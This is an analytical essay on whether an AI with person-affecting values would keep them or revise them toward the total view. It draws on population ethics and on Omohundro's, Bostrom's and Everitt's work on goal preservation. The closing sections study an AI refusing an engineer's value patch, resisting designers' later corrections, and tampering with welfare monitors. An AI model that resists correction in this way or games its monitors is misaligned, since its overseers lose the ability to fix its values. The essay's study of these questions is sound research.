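# Would an AI with person-affecting values keep them or revise them toward the total view?

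## Person-affecting values, the total view and two predictions about an AI

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Most ethical questions are about how to treat the people in a given population. A couple thinking about a third child, or a government planning for the next three centuries, faces a harder question because the decision changes whose interests are at stake. A population axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many people exist.

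Philosophers developed these rankings with human decisions in mind. An AI that could act on a large scale would also need a ranking, even if only an implicit one, and might be able to change it. Suppose such an AI cares about the people who exist and gives no weight to creating new happy people. One prediction is that it will protect those values from change. Another is that it will find them incoherent, treat the incoherence as a mistake and move toward a view that adds up everyone's welfare.

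That second view, the total view, is impersonal. It holds that the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare, whoever has it. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, calculates this sum by multiplying the number of individuals by their average welfare. An outcome can therefore improve just by containing more people, even if nobody who was already there gains anything.

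On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. On many versions, that person must already exist or must exist in both of the outcomes being compared. In a 1976 reply to the philosopher Jan Narveson, Parfit distinguished an impersonal utilitarian principle, that we should increase happiness, from a person-affecting one, that we should do what affects people for the better. Greaves (2015), in *Week 3*, a handout for Oxford students, gives Narveson's slogan for the person-affecting view as "Morality is about making people happy, not making happy people."

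Narveson argues that to benefit people is to make them better off, and that before conception there is nobody whose condition could be improved. In *Population and Having Children Now*, a restatement decades after his first paper, he still holds that parents do not confer life on a child, since no one is there to receive it. But he also writes that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing, and even a reason, so far as it goes, for having them. He denies only that the reason lies in a benefit to the children, and that anyone has a general duty to act on it. An AI that gives new happy lives no weight at all is therefore stricter than Narveson.

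### The replacement choice

Suppose an AI has two options for what happens to ten people. Under Keep, the ten live on, each with 50 units of future welfare. Under Replace, the AI ends their lives painlessly and creates 1,000 new people with 20 units each. A life with 20 units is well worth living. Nothing else in the world changes.

On the total view, Keep scores 10 × 50 = 500 and Replace scores 1,000 × 20 = 20,000, so Replace is better. A fixed-list view counts only the people on a list settled at one time. If that list contains the people who exist when the AI chooses, Keep still scores 500, but Replace scores 0, because the ten have no future welfare left and the thousand are not on the list. An AI that kept updating its list would have to include the thousand once they were alive.

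An AI could give up its person-affecting values completely and still choose Keep, because some impersonal views do not favour Replace. *Population Ethics* lists several rivals to the total view, including the average view, which ranks outcomes by average welfare instead of the sum. This view is as impersonal as the total view, but when applied to the future welfare of whoever is then alive, it favours Keep by 50 to 20. A critical-level view counts a new life only for its welfare above some threshold. If the threshold is 19.5, each of the thousand new lives contributes half a unit, for a total of 500, and the options tie. If the threshold is higher, Keep wins.

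### Guarding a goal and correcting one

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Goal preservation is the claim that an agent has instrumental reason to keep its present final goals. It comes from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who write about advanced AI.

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for more desirable outcomes. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on that paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then act against everything it originally wanted, so if it foresaw this, it would have every reason to prevent the change.

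Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument applies only to final goals, and Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns.

An AI with a fixed list of the ten people predicts that it would choose Replace if it adopted the total view. By its present values, that future is worth 0, and the future in which it stays as it is is worth 500. Switching therefore looks to it like losing everything it cares about, and greater intelligence only helps it see that loss more clearly.

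Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions in which an agent would change its goals. Omohundro's talk mentions a utility function that refers to its own stored value, a function so bulky that deleting unused parts saves resources, and an agent that acquires a taste for retribution to deter attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) adds duress, since a defeated military system would accept changes that preserved some of its original goals rather than be destroyed. Bostrom also includes the resources needed to store goals, and adds the impression an agent's goals make on others, the preferences others have about those goals, and final goals about the agent's own goals, such as becoming compassionate. The last exception matters most here, because an AI that wanted its values to be correct, besides wanting the ten people to live, would have a reason from the start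 to revise them.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is meant to answer the objection that a truly intelligent machine would see something wrong with ignoring the thousand. It holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it is. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen on a future Tuesday. Parfit holds that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, he argues that even if objective moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

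The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it does not imply that an intelligent agent will keep its initial goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) finds the phrase "can freely vary" in Bostrom's formulation ambiguous and distinguishes a strong form of the thesis from a weak one. Its central case is an AI that changes its own utility function for instrumental reasons.

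Reflective correction is an agent's revision of its own values because it judges them mistaken. A woman who finds that two of her beliefs conflict concludes that at least one is false and tries to work out which. People who predict reflective correction expect a capable reasoner to treat conflicting moral commitments the same way. Natural principles behind person-affecting views contradict one another in some cases. The prediction is that the AI would notice this and give up its neutrality about new people as the mistaken commitment.

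Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* describes an argument of this type from Müller and Cannon. They argue that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, so it would be strange if a superintelligence could not. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) examines the distinction behind this argument, between intelligence that serves whatever goal an agent has and intelligence that can also question the goal. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Petersen expresses a similar hope that superintelligence will not lead to the human extinction Bostrom describes.

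The philosopher Totschnig claims that a fully autonomous AI could change its final goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the standard reply that an entity purely fixated on maximising one function will never choose an action it foresees would alter that function. This seems right for such an entity, but Müller, Cannon and Totschnig can accept it and still doubt that every advanced AI would be like that.

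Omohundro's talk, oddly, contains some of the best support for reflective correction. He describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and energy without reaching a place he likes better. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove all such irrationalities, provided this doesn't take too many resources, until it behaves like an agent with a single utility function, which it then protects. On this account, the two predictions describe different stages in one system's development, and whether the AI keeps its concern for existing people depends a good deal on whether that concern is already consistent when it starts to examine itself.

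Bostrom is less confident that an AI would remove its inconsistencies. He observes that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it expects to meet no savvy bookies or refuses to bet, though he allows that people might edit their final goals to reduce inconsistencies. But even removing every inconsistency need not lead to the total view. An AI that cares only about the ten people can consistently rank Keep above Replace, so an argument that its values are inconsistent has to rely on other cases.

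### Requirement, prediction and improvement

People often conflate three questions when they argue about goal change, and answering one does not settle the others. The questions are whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal, whether a given design would keep it, and whether revising it would be an improvement.

The philosopher Rhys Southan, posting as Rhyss, has challenged Omohundro and Bostrom on what rationality requires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, his paper with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent who drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. It acts on the goal while it has it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own. A critic in the online discussion answers with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will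 lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational when she decides not to, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that prevents it.

The critic seems to be right about goals that concern the future, including a concern for ten people's remaining lives. But the paper doesn't rule out a weaker claim, which Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports using decision theory. Even if an agent's intrinsic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases the agent toward preserving them, though it doesn't require the agent to do so.

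What a particular AI would do depends on how it works. A system that scores the whole future by the values it has today will resist the total view, since Replace is worth 0 to it. A system that scores each future moment by the values it will hold at that moment may welcome the change, because after converting it would rate the result at 20,000 rather than 500. Another participant in the discussion found the second design strange, because such a system would want to swap its goals at once for very easy ones. He thought people would probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, partly because humans are roughly like that. Southan found this plausible and noted that the claim is narrower than Omohundro and Bostrom's, which was supposed to hold for almost any intelligent agent, whatever its design.

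Whether the revision would be an improvement is a separate question. The man who ignores future Tuesdays might protect his indifference for life and be no wiser for it, and an AI under threat might adopt values worse than the ones it gave up. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) points out that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. If that standard is the AI's existing concern for the ten people, any change that leads it to choose Replace is a decline. Consistency alone would allow many different sets of values. Moral truth could also serve as the standard, but the verdict would then depend on which population axiology is true, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

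The direction of revision matters because the total view can favour the death of everyone now alive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, a combative guest commentary from September 2026, raises this concern about AI companies. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks. The essay argues that if AIs became sentient and could turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans, total utilitarianism would recommend giving them the resources, even if this meant human extinction. Its evidence about the industry is weaker than its argument. It relies on prominent employees' past ties to effective altruism and on an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior. The forum post calls the essay well informed but objects to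 the impression that effective altruists are generally happy for humans to die out. The essay criticises human staff, but an AI that reached the total view through its own reflection would pose the same danger even if no employee were a utilitarian.

A defender of impartial welfare would start by saying that happiness is worth no less when it belongs to someone who arrives later or whose mind runs on a computer. The defender can add that replacement is rarely the best option, even on the total view. The essay describes a compromise from Carl Shulman and Bostrom's paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. Suppose the ten people could live just as well on that share, and the new population shrank in proportion. The total would be 19,998 + 500 = 20,498, which is more than under Replace. The replacement choice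 excludes this compromise because it allows only two options. According to the essay, the compromise may also be unavailable in reality, since nobody controls outcomes so precisely, and a utilitarian forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs.

The essay's preferred alternative is Eigenism, a theory on which concern for others depends on how closely one is connected to them. The essay says Eigenism does not recommend replacing humans, but in the replacement choice its recommendation depends on the weights. If the ten count in full and each of the thousand counts for one fortieth as much, Keep and Replace tie at 500. If the newcomers have any higher weight, Replace scores higher.

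## What is incoherent in person-affecting values and which repairs are open

An AI that prefers Keep to Replace runs into trouble when it turns that preference into a general rule about whose welfare counts and applies the rule to several outcomes with different people in them. A natural rule compares two outcomes by the welfare of only the people who exist in both. This respects Narveson's point that coming into existence does not make anyone better off, and the verdicts look sensible if you take one pair at a time.

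### A circle of three outcomes

Suppose Pat, Quinn and Ray could exist in these combinations:

| Outcome | Pat | Quinn | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | absent |
| B | absent | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | absent | 3 |

Quinn is the only person in both A and B. She has 3 in B and 2 in A, so B beats A. Ray is the only person in both B and C, and he does better in C, so C beats B. Pat is the only person in both C and A, and he does better in A, so A beats C. The rule ranks the three outcomes in a circle, even though each outcome contains one person at 3 and one at 2.

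In his half of Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994), John Broome derives a longer circle from a more cautious rule. The rule applies only when two outcomes have the same people except for one extra person with a good life, and it ranks them by how well off the people in both are. With the same three names, the circle starts from Pat at 1 and Quinn at 3. Pat alone at 2 is better than that, and Pat at 3 with Ray at 1 is better still. Ray alone at 2 is better again, then Ray at 3 with Quinn at 1, then Quinn alone at 2, each better than the one before. But the starting outcome, Pat at 1 and Quinn at 3, is better than Quinn alone at 2.

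The philosopher Larry Temkin is willing to accept circles. He argues that different considerations can be relevant to different comparisons, so "better than" may not be transitive. C could be better than B, and B better than A, without C being better than A. Broome answers that "better" means having more goodness, and that the comparative of any property is transitive. People round a table can each sit to the left of the next, but only because leftness is not a property that some of them have more of than others. He adds that Temkin's defence does not cover the six-outcome circle. The first two steps in that circle both depend on Pat's welfare, so the criterion stays the same, yet they lead to an outcome that differs from the starting point only in who has the 1 and who has the 3.

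Someone could treat the verdicts as instructions for choosing between two options rather than as claims about which outcome is better. Broome accepts that this removes the contradiction. But an agent following these instructions would have no way to choose when A, B and C are all available, and others could exploit it if it kept swapping round the circle. So I think the charge of incoherence succeeds against anyone who uses this rule to rank outcomes, and anyone who uses it only to choose between two options needs another rule for larger sets of options.

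### Adding a person at 1 or at 2

Many people who reject that rule still think that adding a person with a good life is neutral in itself. Suppose one person has wellbeing 5 whatever happens, and a second person either doesn't exist or exists with wellbeing 1 or 2. If "neutral" means "equally good", the outcomes with her at 1 and at 2 are each as good as the outcome without her, so they are as good as each other. But the outcome with her at 2 is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

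A tempting reply is that it doesn't matter whether she exists, but if she does, she should have 2. Broome tries to make sense of this by treating her welfare as good only if she exists. The Epicureans similarly thought that pleasure is good to have while you are alive but gives you no reason to stay alive. In this case the idea works as a guide to action, because it allows either not creating her or giving her 2, and rules out giving her 1.

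It stops working when the first person's welfare can vary too. Suppose a couple's only child has a welfare of 5. If they have a second, the first and second child could have 6 and 1, or 4 and 4. When we compare these outcomes with having no second child, only the first child counts, so 6 and 1 is better than one child at 5, which is better than 4 and 4. But when both children exist either way, both count. Then 4 and 4 is plausibly better than 6 and 1, because it is equal and has the larger total, so the ranking is circular again.

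Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, concludes that if "neutral" means the world is equally good with or without the added person, there can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a person is neutral. Adding a person above that level makes things better, and adding one below it makes things worse. This is the most solid part of the case for incoherence, since the argument assumes very little beyond transitivity. But it does not show where the level is. On the total view the level is zero, and on a critical-level view it is usually higher. Broome allows that it might depend on how many people there are and how well off they are.

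Neutrality could also mean incomparability. Two options are incomparable, or incommensurate, when neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome gives the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and leaving to join the Free French. If adding someone at 1 and adding her at 2 are both incomparable with leaving her out, it doesn't follow that the two additions are equally good, so the contradiction disappears.

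Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is greedy, meaning that a neutral addition can cancel a real loss. Suppose again that there is one person at 5, and that adding a second person at 1 is neutral. Then 5 and 1 is not worse than 5 alone. Since 4 and 4 is better than 5 and 1, it is not worse than 5 alone either. (If it were, 5 alone would be better than 4 and 4, and therefore better than 5 and 1, so adding the second person at 1 would have made things worse.) Yet in going from 5 alone to 4 and 4, the first person loses a unit and the only other change is neutral.

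Broome thinks this matters in practice. He expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people over the centuries, and also to change the number of people who ever live. If that change is neutral in the greedy way, it can cancel out the badness of the deaths, and global warming is probably neither good nor bad. He finds this absurd and gives up the intuition, at least as a claim about goodness. He says it might survive as a claim about responsibility, because a couple who could make the world better by having a child may do nothing wrong by not having one.

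An AI that repaired its values in this way could lose much of its reason to protect the ten people in the replacement choice. Suppose adding a person is neutral at any welfare level from 10 to 30. If a thousand people at 10 each are added to Keep, the result is not worse than Keep, and its total is 500 + 10,000 = 10,500. Replace has the same 1,010 people, counting the ten who die, and a total of 20,000. If the AI compares outcomes with the same people by their totals, Replace is better than this enlarged Keep, so it cannot be worse than Keep. The same reasoning with a thousand people at 30 each shows that Replace is not better than Keep either. The AI wanted to protect the ten people and ignore the creation of others, but its repaired values give it no objection to the ten deaths. It could object to killing as such, but that would be a separate value.

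Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends the incomparability reading and argues that greediness is acceptable. On his account, two populations are incommensurate when one person may reasonably prefer the larger and another the smaller. I think he is right that greedy neutrality is consistent, but Broome's complaint is still serious for an AI that wants its values to settle cases like the replacement choice.

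### The non-identity problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's case of a community choosing whether to conserve or deplete its natural resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. But the choice affects when people conceive children and with whom, and a different egg and sperm would have produced a different person. Very probably, none of the people who live in the depleted world would have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are still worth living, depletion is not worse for any of them, so a view where "what is bad must be bad for someone" implies that depletion is not worse.

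Most people find it hard to believe that depletion is not worse, but the view becomes inconsistent only if we add the judgment that it is worse, and a defender can reject that judgment. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* lists several philosophers who accept the corresponding verdict about permissibility, including David Heyd, Melinda Roberts and David Boonin. An AI acting on a large scale would constantly face this problem, because almost anything it did would change who was born.

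Dropping the judgment is harder than it looks, though. Thornley, posting as EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, reports an argument by his colleague Tomi Francis. Adam already exists, and either Eve or Steve will be created. In outcome X, Adam has welfare 99 and Eve has 100. In Y, Adam has 100 and Eve has 99. In Z, Adam has 99 and Steve has 1. X and Y are equally good, since they only swap the two people's welfare. Z is worse than Y, because Adam has less and a much worse-off person replaces Eve. So Z is also worse than X. But Adam has 99 in both X and Z, so creating a very happy Eve is better than creating a barely happy Steve, even though it is better for nobody.

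The rule that counts only people who exist in both outcomes yields a contradiction here. It ranks Adam at 100 with Eve equal to Adam at 99 with Eve, and Adam at 99 with Eve equal to Adam at 99 with Steve, but it ranks the first outcome above the last. A fixed-list view with only Adam on the list avoids this because it never counts Eve, so the two outcomes with Eve are not equal. An AI with that view would prefer the outcome where Adam has 100.

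### Repairs that keep the concern for particular people

The fixed-list view appeals mostly because it is simple. It gives every outcome a single score, so its ranking of outcomes cannot be cyclic. If Pat and Quinn are on the list and Ray is not, A scores 5, B scores 3 and C scores 2.

A strict fixed-list AI gives no weight to people who are not on its list. It would see no difference between leaving future generations at a welfare level of 100 and leaving them at 1, and it would see nothing wrong with creating people whose lives are agony. Its designers could make it count the bad lives of people who are not on the list, but then they would have to explain why a bad life counts against creating someone when a good life does not count in favour.

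The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a similar but milder view, in which each population gives more weight to its own members than to people who do not yet exist. For the couple with one child at 5, having no second child is better than having two children at 4 as long as the second child's weight is below a quarter, because the first child's loss of 1 then outweighs the second child's discounted 4. Creating people would be fully neutral only if the weight were zero, and Broome objects that no community could be justified in ignoring outsiders completely. He also thinks the proposal misdescribes the intuition, which is that an unconceived child has no interest in existing at all. And if the couple could settle the division between the children before conceiving the second, they ought to choose 4 and 4 over 6 and 1, although 6 and 1 is better by the existing family's weighting.

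Another repair lets the order of two outcomes depend on what else is available. Francis challenges this repair too. Suppose a hundred people exist at welfare level 40, and an agent could add ten billion more. It could add no one, add the ten billion and put everyone at 41, or add them at 100 and leave the original hundred at 40. Everyone at 41 seems better than no change, because the hundred gain and the newcomers have good lives. The last outcome seems better again, because a hundred people lose 1 each and ten billion gain 59 each. By transitivity, the last outcome is better than no change, although the only difference between them is ten billion extra happy people.

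A defender can reply that putting everyone at 41 beats no change only when nothing better is available for the newcomers. If they could have had 100, leaving them at 41 harms them, and that harm counts against the option. EJT answers that this is harm only in a technical sense. If I could give a stranger £0, £10 or £11 and I give £10, I have "harmed" him by leaving him worse off than he might have been. That seems a fair point about the word, but it does not show that the defender has contradicted himself. He has given up the idea that the ranking of two outcomes stays the same whatever other options are available, and the transitivity argument depends on that idea.

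Many recent defenders of person-affecting views make claims about what we may do, without saying which outcome is better. They hold that we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives when all else is equal. Thornley argues against all such views, starting with a choice between creating Amy at welfare level 1 and creating Bobby at welfare level 100. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views, such as those of Caspar Hare and Johann Frick, require you to create Bobby.

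Narrow views permit creating either Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at 100. Thornley argues against these views by adding a third option, creating both at 10. If creating Amy alone at 1 is still permissible, you may choose it even though Amy would be better off in an equal outcome where Bobby also has a good life. If creating both at 10 is permissible, you may cut Bobby from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life, which even total utilitarianism forbids, since 20 is less than 100. If only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible, adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone. Thornley compares this to the story of the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, heard there was also cherry, and said in that case he would have the blueberry.

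A defender might explain the last result by saying that creating Amy at 1 harms her if she could have had 10. Thornley replies that the supposed remedy, creating Bobby instead, does Amy no good. I agree that this is strange, but people who let rankings depend on the available options already accept that extra options can change a verdict, so I doubt this result alone will change their minds.

Thornley argues against wide views by separating the decisions. Suppose pulling one lever creates Amy with welfare 1, and pulling a second lever later prevents the existence of Bobby, who would have had welfare 100. Wide views permit each pull when it is the only decision, but if the levers are tied together so that you must pull both or neither, they forbid pulling both. A defender therefore has to say either that tying the levers matters, or that because you created Amy, perhaps decades ago, you now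 have to create Bobby. Some theories of rational choice let past decisions bind, since a person can have reason to stick to a plan. Thornley objects that you could not be required to create Bobby for Amy's sake, since she already exists and her life will not change, and that if the requirement were for Bobby's sake, it would apply whether or not you had created Amy.

I find this the harder of the two problems for a defender, though it is a proof only for people who accept that neither tying levers together nor past choices can affect what is permissible. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses cases in which one person divides into two to argue for another dilemma: person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

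### Impersonal repairs and Arrhenius's theorem

An AI could avoid the problems in all these cases by no longer caring who has the welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers thought this was the obvious response to the non-identity problem, and the total view was the leading example. The total view ranks Bobby at 100 above Amy at 1, and A, B and C as equally good.

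The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. Ten people with a welfare of 50 each have a total of 500, while a million people at 0.001 have a total of 1,000, so the total view ranks the million higher. It also implies a harsher version, in which some of the people are miserable. A hundred people at −50 and ten thousand people at 1 have a total of −5,000 + 10,000 = 5,000, so this population is also better than the ten people at 50.

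The average view avoids these results, but it can favour adding a miserable person over adding many happy ones. Start with ten people at 50. Adding a hundred people at 20 lowers the average to about 22.7, while adding one person at −50 lowers it only to about 40.9. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, calls this the Sadistic Conclusion and shows that critical-level views, which value each new life by its welfare minus a threshold, have the same problem. If the threshold is 10, a hundred new people at 9 contribute −100 between them, and one new person at −50 contributes −60. Raising the threshold makes this worse, while lowering it brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, with huge numbers of people just above the threshold.

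Replacing the single threshold with a range gives one form of the incomparability view. If an extra life's welfare falls within the range, the new population is incommensurable with the old one. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* raises old and new objections to both critical-level and critical-range views. According to its abstract, critical-level views cannot avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

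Greaves also describes a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without ever making it worse to add happy people. Theodore Sider devised it as a counterexample and did not recommend it. It gives the best-off person full weight and each successively worse-off person slightly less, so even an infinite number of barely good lives has a limited total value. But if Jim has 100 units of welfare and Bob has 20, moving 40 from Jim to Bob makes things worse, because Jim's welfare gets more weight. The theory therefore favors inequality, which hardly anyone thinks is good in itself.

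Parfit's mere addition paradox reaches the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming that a larger sum of welfare is always better. It starts with ten people at welfare 50. The first step raises them to 51 and adds a thousand people at 1. This hardly seems worse, since the ten gain and the others have lives worth living. The second step gives all 1,010 people 2 each. This seems better, since the total rises from 1,510 to 2,020 and the inequality disappears. If both steps are right, 1,010 people at 2 are better than ten at 50. With enough people added in the first step, the final level can be as close to zero as you like.

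Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a result of this kind from weaker assumptions. No population axiology can meet all five of the following conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the equal population is better.
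- **General non-extreme priority:** for some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of barely good ones is worth a slight loss to one other person.
- **Non-elitism:** lowering one better-off person slightly is worthwhile if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- **Weak non-sadism:** there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
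- **Weak quality addition:** adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

A view does not escape Arrhenius's impossibility result just by leaving some outcomes incomparable. Arrhenius requires an axiology to be transitive but not to rank every pair of outcomes. Several of his conditions require one outcome to be at least as good as another, so a view that makes the two incomparable violates them. The proof does assume that a finite number of steps separates any two welfare levels, and some philosophers have tried to escape it by denying that a series of slight differences connects a poor life to an excellent one. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs of the series of theorems and corrects an apparent problem in the one Arrhenius favours. Eckersley's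 *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) uses such theorems to argue against giving AI systems strict utility functions.

The theorem also applies to person-affecting rankings. A fixed-list view breaks egalitarian dominance, because a thousand strangers at 100 and a thousand other strangers at 1 both score 0. This is the non-identity problem again. For each repair, the table gives a condition it breaks and its verdict in the replacement choice.

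| Repair | Replacement choice | A condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list view | Keep, by 500 to 0 | Egalitarian dominance |
| Least harm, given the available options | Keep, since only Replace harms anyone | The theorem does not apply, as there is no single ranking |
| Incomplete ranking, neutral from 10 to 30 | Neither is better | Weak non-sadism |
| Critical-level view, threshold of 30 | Keep, by 500 to −10,000 | Weak non-sadism |
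| Average view | Keep, by 50 to 20 | Weak non-sadism |
| Total view | Replace, by 20,000 to 500 | Weak quality addition |

If every ranking has to violate some plausible condition, a defender of the total view can fairly say that the Repugnant Conclusion is no longer a special problem for it. Some philosophers deny that the conclusion is repugnant, or think that nearly every credible theory implies some version of it. But this is an argument about which violation is easiest to accept, and an AI could judge that differently without contradicting itself.

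So consistency alone is not enough to establish the total view. An AI that stopped caring about identity, ranked every pair of outcomes and valued each life independently of the others would still have to decide how good a new life must be to improve the world. The total view sets that threshold at zero. A threshold of 30 is just as consistent, and an AI that used it would leave the ten people alive.

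## An agent that maximises a fixed person-affecting utility function

Suppose an AI has a single utility function, the fixed-list view, and its list contains the ten people from the replacement choice. It does whatever it expects to score highest on that function. Tonight an engineer offers it a patch that would install the total view. Tomorrow it will choose between Keep and Replace, using whatever values it then has.

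If the AI accepted the patch, it would choose Replace tomorrow. Its current utility function assigns 0 to Replace and 500 to Keep, so it refuses. It doesn't need to believe that the total view is false or be fond of its own values. It treats the patch as a threat to the ten people, like a gas leak in their building.

The AI would still accept the patch if its expected benefits were large enough. Suppose the patch also contains medical software that would give each of the ten 60 units instead of 50. If Replace is certain to be an option tomorrow, the patch is still worth 0. But if the chance of that is only q, and otherwise the ten simply live on, the patch is worth (1 − q) × 600, which is more than the 500 from refusing whenever q is below one in six. At q = 10%, the patch is worth 540, so the AI accepts it and adopts the total view, even though it has found nothing wrong with its person-affecting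 view.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

The refusal depends on the AI predicting what its successor would do and scoring that prediction with its present utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled Omohundro's argument mathematically and used the model to work out what happens when either condition is missing.

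At each time step in the model, the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is what it observes. An action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have from the next step on, which can always be its current one. A utility function gives each history of actions and percepts a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. A policy specifies an action for every history.

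The agent picks the action with the highest value Q, and the paper compares three ways of calculating Q:

- **Hedonistic:** Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]
- **Ignorant:** Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)]
- **Realistic:** Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value, uₜ is the agent's present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one it will have after acting. V is the value of everything that happens later if the agent follows the policy in brackets. That policy is π if the agent assumes it will keep following its current plan, and πₜ₊₁ if it accounts for how the rewrite will change its behaviour. The subscript in Vₜ means that the present function also determines the value of all later steps. In the hedonistic formula, the function the agent has at each later step determines that step's value.

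With the welfare totals left in their original units, the three agents score the patch like this:

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Score if it refuses | Score if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | 500 | 20,000 |
| Ignorant | The present one | 500 | 500 |
| Realistic | The present one | 500 | 0 |

The ignorant agent expects to choose Keep tomorrow whichever utility function it installs tonight, so it is indifferent to the patch. Everitt and colleagues prove that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in a rewrite, so an ignorant agent may rewrite itself at any time or never. If the patch came with one extra unit of welfare for one of the ten, the agent would accept it, because it would expect 501 units instead of 500, and the next day it would choose Replace. Everitt and colleagues expect this flaw in agents whose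 designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world. A fixed-list AI of this kind could end up with the total view by accident.

The realistic agent is the one Omohundro had in mind. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible percept. Every percept in the model has positive probability, so installing this successor would lower the expected score, which an agent acting optimally would not do. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. Bill Hibbard had earlier showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, however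 the agent breaks ties.

The realistic agent may still change its function. If nothing it could observe would lead to a choice where the two views differ, it loses nothing by adopting the total view and might do so to save memory. The theorem also covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a successor could have terrible instructions for situations that its own earlier actions have ruled out.

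Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology. They measure performance by the original utility function, taking account of the effects of rewriting, and a realistic agent is defined as one that maximises exactly that. The theorem is still useful because it makes the conditions for goal preservation explicit, and two of its assumptions matter a lot here. The first is that utility depends only on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not on rewrites as such. This excludes an AI that wants its own values to be correct, which was among Bostrom's exceptions. The second is that what the agent observes never depends on which utility function it has installed, which excludes cases where someone inspects the AI's values and treats it differently because of them.

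The AI could also keep its function and still fail to protect the ten people. Suppose its function scores readings from monitors that track their welfare. The theorem does not stop the AI from tampering with the monitors, since that changes the function's input, not the function itself. A realistic agent also resists good changes to its function as firmly as bad ones. If the designers realised next year that they should have included newborn children, the AI would try to stop them from correcting the list, because any help for the children could take something away from the ten.

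### Why a higher score is not a correction

The hedonistic agent wants the total view, but this resembles reflective correction only when the agent has a limited set of utility functions to choose from.

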